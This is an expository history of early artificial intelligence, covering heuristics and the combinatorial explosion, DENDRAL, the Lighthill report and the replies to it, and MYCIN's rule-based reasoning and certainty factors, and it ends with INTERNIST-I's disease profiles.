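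Means-ends analysis is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that usually helps but can be wrong. Programs need heuristics because the possibilities multiply with every step, in proofs as in checkers and chess. This growth is called the *combinatorial explosion*, and faster computers only slightly extend how far a program can search. If ten moves are possible at every step of a proof, a machine ten times as fast can search only one step deeper in the same time. The 800-fold gain in addition speed between the Ferranti Mark 1 and the SUMEX machine would therefore have added fewer than three steps. But if knowledge of the subject rules out eight of the ten moves at each step, the number of ten-step sequences falls from ten billion to 2^10, or 1,024.

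An early geometry program shows how such knowledge works. Herbert Gelernter of IBM, using an idea of Minsky's, gave his program the coordinates of a diagram that fitted the theorem. To prove two lines equal in length, the program looked for a pair of possibly congruent triangles containing them. It first measured the triangles in the diagram and attempted a proof only if they matched. McCarthy judged that the program did better than high school students within a part of plane geometry that excluded circles and the drawing of extra lines.

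Most later work on theorem proving took the opposite approach. Alan Robinson's *resolution* method works on any problem stated in a standard logical language. The program assumes that the desired conclusion is false and combines this assumption with the given facts until it reaches a contradiction. To show that a square is a rectangle, for instance, it assumes that the figure is not a rectangle. Since every square is a rectangle, the figure cannot be a square, which contradicts the given fact that it is one.

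The method is sound, but McCarthy complained that it offered no good way to add heuristics for a particular subject, and that programs using it produced masses of trivial conclusions. Feigenbaum thought its generality caused these problems. Once every problem is in the same logical form, a program can't easily use the features specific to each problem, and only those features could shorten the search much. The programs found only "shallow" proofs, and by 1975 researchers had set aside most work on general problem solvers.

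Research on language led to the same conclusion. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, gives two sentences that researchers used as an example, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". Grammar alone cannot establish that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second, because the reader also has to know that there are fruit flies but no time flies.

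However, people did not necessarily have to write such knowledge down. In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM began to recognize speech using statistics, collected from large amounts of text, about which words tend to follow one another. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took a whole night to process each sentence. Hand-written knowledge was the best approach the computers of 1975 could support, but that does not mean that AI requires it.

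### DENDRAL

The leading example of the new approach was DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford had begun in the mid-1960s. It interpreted the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks up molecules and measures the masses of the fragments. A chemist who knows which atoms a molecule contains can use these masses to work out how the atoms are connected.

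The formula C₂H₆O, for instance, fits both ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether. Ethanol tends to break between its two carbon atoms, which leaves a fragment of mass 31. Dimethyl ether has no bond between carbon atoms, so a strong signal at 31 suggests ethanol. Choosing between two candidates is easy, but the number of candidates rises steeply as molecules grow. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 different structures, and 20 carbon atoms with 42 hydrogen atoms can form 366,319.

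DENDRAL was still a search program. It used the rules of chemical bonding to systematically generate every structure that a formula allows, and discarded most of them using knowledge about unstable molecules and the ways molecules break up. It then ranked the rest by plausibility. Feigenbaum rated its performance as generally very competent and, for a few families of molecules, in the "world's champion" class.

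Acquiring the knowledge was slow because a computer scientist had to sit with a chemist day after day to draw out the facts and rules of thumb the chemist used. Feigenbaum called this a bottleneck and did not believe the field could go on building every program by hand. He put some hope in a companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, which had examined the spectra of aromatic acids and found rules for how these compounds break up, rules the project's chemists had not spelled out.

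### Six areas compared

The table gives one achievement for each main area of research, mostly from Feigenbaum's and McCarthy's accounts.

| Area | Achievement | Restriction that made it possible | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Chess programs earned tournament ratings of about 1750; master level starts at 2200 | Fixed rules and complete information about the position | Tested |
| Language | SHRDLU obeyed typed commands and answered questions | It discussed only a simulated table with blocks, boxes and pyramids | Demonstrated |
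| Robots | Shakey planned its own actions and recovered when some of them failed | It worked in prepared rooms with a few large, simple objects | Demonstrated |
| Vision | Programs described pictures of piled-up solids, even with shadows | Every object had flat faces | Demonstrated |
| Speech | Hearsay recognized spoken chess moves | The speaker talked only about a chess game | Demonstrated |
| Scientific analysis | DENDRAL matched the best chemists on some problems | It covered certain families of molecules | Tested |

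Tournament results against people gave an independent measure of chess programs, but the other areas had no such measure. The claim that DENDRAL equaled chemists, for example, comes from Feigenbaum, who helped build the program.

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his doctoral thesis, attracted the most attention. A user could tell it to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid, or ask which cube was on the table. It combined grammar with knowledge of where everything was, which helped it interpret ambiguous commands. For example, "put the pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the block is already in the box or that the pyramid should end up there, and SHRDLU could check which reading fitted the scene. Its fame came largely from one long conversation that Winograd chose and published.

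Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, used its sensors to build a model of its surroundings, planned a series of actions within the model, and then tried to carry them out. Its planner used a form of means-ends analysis, the General Problem Solver's method, in a more specialized system. A second program monitored each plan as Shakey carried it out, because the robot could slip or find an object out of place.

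Hearsay, a program at Carnegie Mellon University that recognised spoken chess moves, had separate parts that used knowledge of speech sounds, grammar and chess. The chess knowledge helped because only a few of the moves a speaker could name are legal in any one position. If the program could not identify a word, it could favour the interpretations that made sense on the board.

None of the six had clearly reached routine use. The closest cases in Feigenbaum's review were the MATHLAB programs, which helped scientists manipulate algebraic formulas, and a program for planning chemical syntheses, which chemists were using to help with one new compound. Programmers outside AI did use some of the field's by-products, such as the programming language LISP.

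McCarthy also pointed out that these programs were hard to teach. A person can tell a chess player about a new kind of checkmate in a few sentences. To give a program the same information, a programmer had to understand the program in detail and change it in several places, as if teachers had to be "brain surgeons reconnecting nerve cells".

### The Lighthill report

The field's most influential critic was an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked him for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers and finished his report in July 1972. Lighthill's argument in *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) has five steps.

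1. AI consists of three kinds of work. Category A, advanced automation, aims to replace people at particular tasks. Category C uses computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, "Building Robots", imitates human abilities without putting them to practical use, and in Lighthill's sense it includes SHRDLU and chess programs.
2. Categories A and C have clear aims, but each has more in common with neighbouring fields than with the other. A belongs with engineering and computer science, and C with psychology and neurobiology.
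3. AI is therefore a single field only if category B forms a bridge between them, by producing results that both can use.
4. General programs in category B break down on large problems because of the combinatorial explosion. Those that succeed do so on narrow problems, with knowledge that people have supplied.
5. Category B has therefore failed as a bridge, and there is little reason to support AI as a unified field.

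Although Lighthill criticized much of the field, he called DENDRAL an excellent example of category A and praised Winograd's thesis at length. But he observed that Winograd's program, SHRDLU, needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming just to hold a slow conversation about a table top. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend its methods to a much wider subject.

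The fourth step contains two claims, and the first has better evidence. Researchers agreed that general search fails on large problems, and Feigenbaum and McCarthy would write much the same. Lighthill also believed that the combinatorial explosion would return as a program's stored knowledge grew, because the program would have to consider ways of combining the facts. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs and a thousand facts form 499,500, so ten times the knowledge produces about a hundred times as many pairs, and about a thousand times as many groups of three. A program can avoid this only if it can tell which facts are relevant without trying all the combinations. In 1972 nobody had built a program with enough knowledge to test whether this was possible.

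### The replies

The council published the report in 1973 with four responses, collected in *Lighthill 1973 Report*. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, objected to the third step. He argued that category B was basic research with its own aim, to find the principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not an animal or a useful machine uses them. McCarthy made the same objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* and said that Lighthill had left out what should be the field's main scientific activity.

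Donald Michie, who founded the Edinburgh group that did much of Britain's work on robots, compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that aerodynamics links aircraft design to the study of birds, and that wind tunnels are equipment for testing aerodynamics rather than the link itself. He admitted that the corresponding theory of intelligence was still primitive. This was a significant concession, because Lighthill had complained that category B, building robots, had produced so little.

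McCarthy answered that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to deal with it. Sutherland called Lighthill's pessimism about large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith", because it was too early to know how far heuristics would go. As evidence of progress, he cited programs that used knowledge of solid shapes to interpret poor pictures. If the most plausible shape had an edge that the program had missed, the program could re-examine that part of the picture.

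Lighthill and McCarthy also disagreed about landing aircraft. Lighthill had pointed out that conventional engineering, without any AI, had produced an automatic landing system with a certified failure rate of less than one in ten million. McCarthy replied that this system followed radio signals to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. He said that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows and potholes on it would require AI, but acknowledged that AI was not nearly ready for such problems.

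Some responses defended the field, but Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly agreed with Lighthill. He argued that AI researchers took credit for several programming ideas that were older or had come from elsewhere, and he called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh thought the main value of AI was scientific, because a theory of the mind written as a program has to be precise, and its defects appear as soon as the program runs. He suggested the name "cognitive science" for the subjects that would benefit.

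McCarthy also criticized the field, which he rated as "only moderately successful". He wrote that much AI research had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining which mechanisms made it work. By then the two sides agreed about most of the results but disagreed about whether there was a general science of intelligence to discover, and the record up to 1973 was not enough to settle that question.

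The report's independence is also in doubt. Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the research council was worried about costs and gave Lighthill a fairly strong indication of what it expected him to find. The historian Jon Agar, in *What is science for?* (2020), puts more weight on Lighthill's convictions. He traces the criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. This does not show that Lighthill's argument was wrong, but his conclusion should not be treated as a neutral assessment.

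### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

An "AI winter" is a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it collapse. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) repeats the conventional account that the first one lasted from the mid-1970s to 1980 and that the Lighthill report marked its start. The historian Thomas Haigh rejects this account in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM.

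Haigh's best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership therefore grew by about 19 percent a year before the report and about 23 percent a year after it. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

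These figures measure interest rather than funding, and joining a society costs much less than running a laboratory. Haigh accepts that the best-known American laboratories may have suffered. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose, and the agency began to attach more conditions to its grants. Skinner likewise describes pressure on research budgets during what was otherwise an "immensely fruitful" period. Researchers at those laboratories later wrote many of the memoirs and gave many of the speeches, which may explain why people across the field remember a winter.

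Lighthill's influence outside Britain is harder to establish. The American restrictions grew out of the Vietnam War and concern about military power over universities, and they would probably have come without him. The evidence fits tighter funding at some prominent laboratories better than a general collapse. A much clearer slump came after the boom of the 1980s, when attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak.

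### Why medicine came next

Medicine appeared to suit the methods that had worked for DENDRAL. Feigenbaum expected the next successful applications to have a carefully limited subject and close cooperation with human experts. Medical specialties already divide knowledge into limited subjects. For example, a program that advises on glaucoma, an eye disease, does not need information about broken bones. By 1975 researchers were working on programs that advised on glaucoma and, in the case of MYCIN, on the choice of antibiotics.

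Hospitals also had an obvious need for such a program. Specialists were scarce, especially at night and in small hospitals, and a doctor treating a serious infection often had to choose a drug before the laboratory had identified the organism. Studies of hospital prescribing had found that doctors often gave antibiotics to patients who did not need them, or chose drugs that specialists considered wrong. A program could help by bringing ordinary prescribing closer to the standard of the best specialists, even if it did not surpass them.

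One of DENDRAL's main advantages was that the rules of chemical bonding let it generate every possible molecular structure and then eliminate the wrong ones. Medicine has no comparable theory for generating every condition a patient might have, and the evidence is often incomplete or misleading. Doctors reason from many separate lessons of experience, most of which hold only some of the time, and a medical program would need a way to represent these lessons and weigh them against one another.

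## How MYCIN reasoned from rules

MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge from human experts. It advised doctors on antibiotics for two serious infections, bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and meningitis (infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). Growing the infecting organism from a sample of blood or spinal fluid usually takes a day or more. Until then, the doctor has only partial evidence, such as the shape of the bacteria under a microscope or the patient's medical history.

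*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) divides MYCIN's task into four decisions. The program had to decide whether any organism was causing significant disease, what that organism probably was, which drugs might work against it, and which drug or combination was best. If it found no significant infection, it skipped the last two decisions and advised against treatment.

Edward Shortliffe wrote the first version of MYCIN for his doctoral thesis at Stanford. He worked with Bruce Buchanan, one of the creators of DENDRAL, and with two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, who supplied medical knowledge. The group published its first article on MYCIN in 1973. The program had 200 rules in 1975. In a grant application from about 1976, Cohen counted some 400, including more than 100 that the group had added for meningitis. The program had almost 500 rules by 1978, when the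 group stopped work on the infectious disease rules. According to the project's retrospective, *Major Lessons from This Work*, the program contained the names of 120 organisms, but rules connected evidence directly to only 25 of them. It reached the others through tables or the patient's earlier cultures.

### What a rule contained

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as *production rules*, statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". The table shows the parts of one rule, slightly reworded.

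| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise, condition 1 | The organism is Gram-positive (it keeps a violet dye) |
| Premise, condition 2 | It is a coccus (a round bacterium) |
| Premise, condition 3 | It grows in chains |
| Conclusion | The organism is a streptococcus |
| Certainty factor | 0.7, which the program translated as "suggestive evidence" |

The rules and some tables of facts made up the *knowledge base*, which the programmers kept separate from the program that applied it. When somebody entered a new rule for identifying an organism, the system automatically added it to the list of rules to try for that purpose, so nobody had to specify how it related to the others. McCarthy had complained that teaching a program a new fact was like brain surgery, and MYCIN's separate rules partly solved this problem.

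Getting the rules from the physicians was harder than storing them. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another account from within the project, reports that Cohen and Axline were not used to analyzing their own reasoning, and that it was "totally useless" to ask them for everything they knew. The group had first tried to represent the knowledge as a network of concepts joined by labelled links, but even a page or two of a medical textbook was hard to convert.

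The programmers made progress when they discussed difficult patients with the physicians, one patient at a time. They asked for the reason behind each question or decision and wrote it down as a rule. The physicians could then read the rule, criticize it and watch how it changed the program's advice. Drawing out an expert's knowledge and putting it into a form that a program can use became known as *knowledge engineering*. It was still slow, for the same reason that Feigenbaum had called it a bottleneck in DENDRAL. By 1976 the group also had a program that let physicians add rules themselves, in a restricted form of English, when they disagreed with MYCIN's advice. The project's clinical experts met regularly to decide which rules to keep.

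### A consultation, step by step

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session on 3 June 1978 about a real patient, a 34-year-old man who had developed meningitis in January 1977. His doctors at Stanford had chosen his treatment without MYCIN. They had been giving him the antibiotic cephalothin, which one of MYCIN's rules excluded for meningitis. A stained smear of his spinal fluid showed no organisms, so the program had to work from his history and symptoms.

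The program used *backward chaining*, working from a goal to the rules that could establish it, and then to the facts those rules needed. One chain in the session went as follows.

1. Every consultation began with the same rule, RULE092. If some organism requires treatment, and the program has also considered organisms that no culture has revealed, it should list the drugs likely to work and choose the best.
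2. To apply this rule, the program needed to know which organisms might be present. It therefore looked up the rules with conclusions about organisms that had not appeared in any culture or smear.
3. One of these was RULE545, which had six conditions. The infection is meningitis, the smear showed nothing, the infection is bacterial, the patient has not had neurosurgery, he is more than ten days old, and he caught the infection in hospital. The program had already established the first five.
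4. It asked the user about the sixth condition, as question 35 of the session.
5. The user answered yes, so the program recorded evidence for several organisms that cause infections in hospitals, with a factor of 0.75 for *E. coli* and 0.5 for *Klebsiella*.

When MYCIN lacked a piece of information, it could ask the user or try to infer it from its rules. For laboratory results, it asked the user first and turned to its rules only if the user did not know the answer. For matters of judgment, such as whether an organism was just a contaminant, it tried the rules first.

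A single rule rarely settled a medical question, so the program tried every rule that could contribute to the answer. RULE578, for instance, added evidence for *Pseudomonas* if the patient had serious burns, as this man did. To avoid circular reasoning, the program ignored any rule that depended on a question it was already trying to answer.

Backward chaining kept the questions relevant, but their order could seem strange. Physicians were annoyed when the program did not ask for basic information first, so the programmers added a fixed set of opening questions. Users still could not volunteer important information and had to wait for the program to ask for it.

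### Choosing the drugs

After question 39 the program listed four organisms that treatment should cover: *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella* and the pneumococcus. It then chose drugs in a separate step that did not use backward chaining.

For each organism, MYCIN stored the probability that strains found at Stanford's hospital would be sensitive to each drug. For *Pseudomonas* the 1976 figures were 0.96 for gentamicin and 0.65 for carbenicillin. The program replaced these averages with the patient's own laboratory results when it had them. It looked for effective drugs, checked for reasons not to use them, such as allergies, and tried to cover several organisms with one drug. In Shortliffe's original version, it could also leave a patient on a drug that might work, even if it would otherwise have chosen another.

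In the 1978 session the program asked about allergies, kidney function and weight. It recommended 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours and 119 milligrams of gentamicin every eight hours. It calculated these doses for a 70-kilogram patient, using 50 milligrams of ampicillin and 1.7 milligrams of gentamicin per kilogram. The user then rejected ampicillin, and the program offered gentamicin with penicillin instead.

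Shortliffe wrote the drug selection as an ordinary procedure because it was hard to express as separate rules, so the early program could not explain its choice of drugs the way it explained its diagnoses. William Clancey, then a doctoral student, later rewrote the drug selection so that a procedure generated combinations of drugs and rules were used to evaluate them.

### Answering WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed, in LISP code, the rule MYCIN was using. At weekly meetings, the group realized that an English version would also help a doctor understand why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis, another student, developed the idea into two commands, WHY and HOW.

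In the 1978 session, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught meningitis in hospital, and the user typed WHY. The program displayed RULE545, with the five conditions it had already established and the one it was asking about. The user then typed HOW 2.3 to ask how it had concluded that the infection was bacterial, and the program listed seven rules that had contributed to that conclusion. When the user asked how it had established that the patient was more than ten days old, it cited the user's answer to question 2, which gave the patient's age.

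Each WHY moved one step up the chain, towards the goal. When the program asked about burns, a first WHY produced RULE578 and a second produced RULE092, the rule that had started the consultation. HOW moved in the other direction, to the rules or answers that supported a condition. The program could do this because it recorded which rules it had used for each conclusion and each question.

However, retracing the rules did not explain why they were true. Clancey discovered this when he tried to use MYCIN's knowledge in GUIDON, a teaching program. He reported in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that it was "completely surprising" how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. A specialist who reads that burns suggest *Pseudomonas* probably already knows why, but a student does not, and so cannot judge when an unusual patient is an exception to the rule.

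MYCIN's rules all had the same form, whether they recorded definitions, causes or correlations. For example, *E. coli* is a Gram-negative rod by definition, streptomycin can cause deafness, and outbreaks of one kind of meningitis are only correlated with crowded housing. Some rules had a written justification and a reference to a medical journal, but the program could only display these notes and could not reason with them. When criticized for not separating the types of knowledge, the group replied that the program gave good advice without doing so. Its members still came to think that separating them would make a knowledge base easier to build, maintain and teach from.

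### The arithmetic of certainty factors

DENDRAL's rules gave definite conclusions, but Cohen and Axline used phrases such as "lends credence to" to describe what a finding meant. The group therefore gave most rules a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how strongly the evidence supports or opposes the conclusion. A factor of 1 means the conclusion is definitely true, and −1 means it is definitely false. A factor of 0 means there is no evidence, or the evidence for and against is balanced. Users could qualify their own answers with a number out of ten.

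The calculation has three parts:

premise = the smallest factor among its conditions

result of a rule = premise × the rule's own factor

two supporting results, *a* and *b*, combine as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

Suppose a rule has three conditions with certainty factors of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The premise requires all three, so it is only as certain as the weakest and gets 0.6. If the rule's own factor is 0.8, the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

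If two rules support the same organism with results of 0.7 and 0.4, the combined factor is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The first result leaves a gap of 0.3 below certainty, and the second closes 40 percent of that gap. Starting with 0.4 gives the same answer, because 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 is also 0.82. The total never exceeds 1, however many rules agree.

The published consultation appears to follow this arithmetic. The last figure it shows for a bacterial infection is 0.98, and RULE545 has a factor of 0.75 for *E. coli*. Multiplying the two gives 0.735, and the program printed 0.74. If a second rule, RULE557, also contributed 0.735, the total would be 0.735 + 0.735 × 0.265 = 0.93, the next figure the program printed.

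A condition counted as true only if its factor was above 0.2. Two rules that each gave 0.1 combined to only 0.19, which was not enough, but a third such rule raised the total to 0.27. The programmers chose the threshold by trial, not from the theory, to stop the program from asking long series of questions about very unlikely possibilities.

Evidence against a conclusion was harder to handle. The first version added up the evidence on each side and subtracted the total against from the total for. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the project's account of how certainty factors developed, gives an example in which eight or nine rules support an organism with a total of 0.999 and a single rule opposes it with 0.8. The difference is 0.199, just below the threshold, so one rule cancels all the others. In about 1977 the group began dividing the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two amounts,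 which in this example gives 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99.

The method also works poorly with large numbers of weak rules. Ten rules with results of 0.3 combine to 1 − 0.7^10, or 0.97, so enough weak evidence makes any organism look nearly certain. This was not a serious problem in MYCIN, because only a few rules usually applied to any one conclusion.

### The conflict with probability theory

A certainty factor is not a probability. It measures how much the evidence changes the probability, so a high factor can go with a fairly low probability. For evidence in favour of a hypothesis, the factor is roughly the share of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence covers:

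(probability after the evidence − probability before it) / (1 − probability before it)

Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that ranking hypotheses by certainty factor can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a patient could have either or both of two conditions. The evidence raises the probability of the first from 0.8 to 0.9, and of the second from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, while the second's is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

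Adams also showed that much of the method was equivalent to ordinary probability theory with strong independence assumptions, which Shortliffe and Buchanan had not recognized. These assumptions limit the numbers an expert can consistently give. If one patient in eleven has a disease, a finding with a strength of 0.7 covers 70 percent of the distance from 1/11 to certainty, raising the probability to 8/11, eight times what it was. A finding with a strength of 0.4 would alone raise it from 1/11 to 5/11, five times what it was.

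If the two findings are independent, both in the whole population and among people with the disease, then finding both multiplies the starting probability of 1/11 by eight and by five. The result is 40/11, or about 3.6, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. With the first strength at 0.7, the second would have to be below 0.04 to avoid this. MYCIN's experts set each number separately, and the method included no warning about this limit.

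David Heckerman, who worked on medical expert systems at Stanford, took the criticism further in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. He argued that MYCIN's rule for combining evidence requires stronger assumptions than the ones its builders wanted to avoid in simple probability programs. Those programs assume that findings are independent among cases of the same kind. MYCIN's method also assumes that they are independent among all the other cases taken together. One of Heckerman's examples is identifying an unknown aircraft from its speed and size. Within each type of aircraft, the two clues may well be independent. But if the other types include a large, fast one and a small, slow one, then speed is a strong indicator of size among all the other types taken together.

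Another of Heckerman's examples concerns a burglar alarm. A neighbour phones to say that your alarm is ringing, and with Heckerman's numbers, the certainty factor for a burglary is about 0.5. Then the radio reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. A burglary should now seem less likely, because the earthquake explains the ringing. But in a system like MYCIN, the earthquake makes it more certain that the alarm rang, which is evidence of burglary, so the factor for burglary rises to about 0.97. Adding a rule that counts earthquakes as evidence against burglary doesn't solve the problem, because it would also apply when the alarm had not rung.

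Heckerman also objected to the direction of the rules. They go from symptom to disease, but doctors find it easier to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom. That number is also more stable, because the chance that a patient with a fever has a particular disease depends on how common each disease that causes fever is at the time.

MYCIN's builders replied that the program did not need to identify one best diagnosis, only a group of organisms worth treating, so mistakes in ranking within the group often did no harm. They also argued that when there are many possible organisms, each is initially improbable, and a certainty factor is then close to a probability. A full calculation, they added, would have required more numbers than the experts were willing or able to supply. Adams thought that the method's difficulties probably did little damage in MYCIN because its chains of reasoning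 were short and its hypotheses simple, but warned that the method might fail in other fields.

These replies defend the program better than the theory, as the group eventually conceded. Its retrospective calls the attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory "flawed" and adds that the factors mixed likelihood with danger. For example, although other organisms also infect burns, the rule about burns mentions only *Pseudomonas*, because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Shortliffe later worked with one of his critics, Heckerman, on *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which described the limits of the method and recommended a different one based on probability.

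### Rules that were not independent

The group had debated some of these problems in early 1976. Victor Yu, a physician who was writing the meningitis rules, gave many of them factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. None of these rules could pass the threshold by itself, but Yu intended them to add up, just as doctors collect small signs until they have enough to justify treatment.

Clancey doubted that combining weak pieces of evidence would always give the right result. In a memo to the group, he imagined a program that decides whether to carry an umbrella, using rules that each seemed reasonable separately. A forecast with a 20 percent chance of rain counts 0.1 in favour of rain, many clouds also count 0.1, and summer counts −0.9. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the method in use at the time gave 0.19 − 0.9 = −0.71, so the program would decide against the umbrella. Clancey's own judgment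 was about 0.5 in favour of rain, because clouds and a forecast of rain are unusual in summer and are therefore stronger evidence then.

Yu answered that the findings in his rules were independent. He also argued that precise guidelines for choosing the numbers were valuable because outside doctors could challenge them, which mattered when lives were at stake. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system. Yu thought the guidelines would make this easier. He saw a greater risk in the older rules for blood infections, and wrote that a newcomer's addition to those would probably cause the system to malfunction.

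This exchange weakens the claim that anyone could easily extend a program made of separate rules. Adding a rule took little effort, but somebody had to check how it would combine with the existing ones. Five hundred rules form 124,750 pairs. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, but Clancey's test of independence also applies to larger groups of rules that support the same conclusion.

In practice, the group put closely related evidence into a single rule, looked for overlaps between rules and adjusted the certainty factors by hand. It kept some overlaps so that the program could still reach a conclusion when a measurement was missing. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, and with a separate rule for each, the program can use whichever is available. When it has both, it may count largely the same evidence twice.

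### How much the exact numbers mattered

In 1979, Clancey and Gregory Cooper tested whether MYCIN's advice depended on precise certainty factors. Using ten meningitis cases, they rounded the factors in all the rules to increasingly coarse scales. The original scale had steps of 0.001, and on the coarsest scale every positive factor became 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Approximate step between allowed values | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with different drugs |
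|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.33 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The program's drug recommendations were much more stable than its diagnoses. Even when it could use only three values, it recommended the same drugs in seven of the ten cases, mainly because one antibiotic works against many organisms. Short chains of reasoning also helped by limiting how much errors could compound, and a single rule often settled a conclusion.

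Yu had denied in 1976 that the meningitis rules were insensitive to the numbers. The test supports him on the list of organisms, which changed in three cases even with steps of 0.2, but it favours Clancey on the choice of drugs, which is what a doctor acts on. The test was small, and because rounding raises some factors and lowers others, many of the errors probably cancelled out. Rounding does not simulate the error of an expert who consistently overestimates the evidence for one organism.

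### What the design showed, and EMYCIN

The builders were somewhat surprised that such a simple design worked. Specialists rated MYCIN's advice highly in formal trials, although the program just looked up relevant rules and worked backward through them. The group claimed that these techniques were sufficient for expert-level advice in a narrow field, not that they were necessary or the best available. The sensitivity test supports this claim because it suggests that the advice depended more on the content of the rules than on careful adjustment of the numbers.

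MYCIN also provides some evidence on Lighthill's prediction that the combinatorial explosion would return as a program's knowledge grew. There are more than three billion ways to choose six organisms from 120, so the program could not have examined every combination. It did not need to, because it collected evidence for each organism separately and looked only at rules that could help with the current question. The search remained manageable with 500 rules, but combinations were still difficult for the people who wrote the rules, because they had to foresee how the rules would interact. Lighthill had much larger stores of knowledge in mind, and MYCIN was too small to show whether either problem could be controlled at that scale.

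Because MYCIN's rules were separate from its program, the program could potentially work with rules for other subjects. In October 1975 Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe considered, in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, how far the method depended on its subject. The group later removed the knowledge of infections and kept the parts that chained rules, asked questions and gave explanations. They called the result EMYCIN, and an expert in another field could supply it with new rules. Systems built this way included PUFF, which interpreted tests of lung function, and SACON, which gave engineering advice. SACON did not need to handle uncertainty, because every rule had a certainty factor of 1.

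EMYCIN suited problems in which the answer came from a fixed list, the facts were available at one time, and an expert needed to think for a while but not for days. It was less suitable when conditions kept changing or when steps had to follow a strict order. Two later medical projects, VM and ONCOCIN, had such requirements, and the Stanford researchers abandoned EMYCIN in both because adapting it would have meant redesigning almost every part.

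## Diagnosis by scoring, causal networks and probability

Rules like MYCIN's were one of several ways to put medical knowledge into a program. Other groups in the 1970s wrote programs that compared a patient with stored descriptions of diseases, followed chains of cause and effect, or calculated probabilities from hospital records. Most physicians nevertheless came to treat "artificial intelligence" and "rule-based" as almost the same thing, a mistake that Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) tried to correct in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*.

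### INTERNIST-I and its disease profiles

INTERNIST-I, one of the SUMEX projects of 1975 under its earlier name, DIALOG, covered a far wider subject than MYCIN. Harry Pople, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, and Jack Myers, a professor of medicine there, took on all of internal medicine, the specialty that deals with diseases of the heart, liver, kidneys and other organs in adults. Schwartz and his co-authors doubted that anyone could capture so broad a field in rules, and INTERNIST-I had no rules in MYCIN's sense. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) described the program in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*.

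Its basic unit was the disease profile, a list of the findings that doctors have reported in patients with a disease. A finding could be a symptom, a fact from the patient's history, a physical sign or a laboratory result. The profile for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, has about 75 of them. Each finding in a profile has two numbers:

- The *evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a doctor who sees the finding should suspect this disease. At 0 the finding is too common to suggest anything, and at 5 it occurs in no other disease.
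- The *frequency*, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. At 1 they rarely have it, and at 5 essentially all of them do.

A third number, the *import*, depends on the finding and not on the disease. It runs from 1, for a finding that healthy people often have, to 5, for one that the final diagnosis must explain.

Evoking strength and frequency can be very different for the same finding. Loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in alcoholic hepatitis because most patients with the disease lose their appetite, but an evoking strength of 0 because so many other illnesses also cause it.

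All three numbers represented judgments, because nobody had published exact figures for most findings. Myers and a series of medical students studied the diseases one by one, reading the literature and consulting specialists. By 1982 they had profiled over 500 diseases with about 3,550 findings. This took 15 person-years, or roughly a week and a half per disease. The group estimated that the profiles covered 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine.

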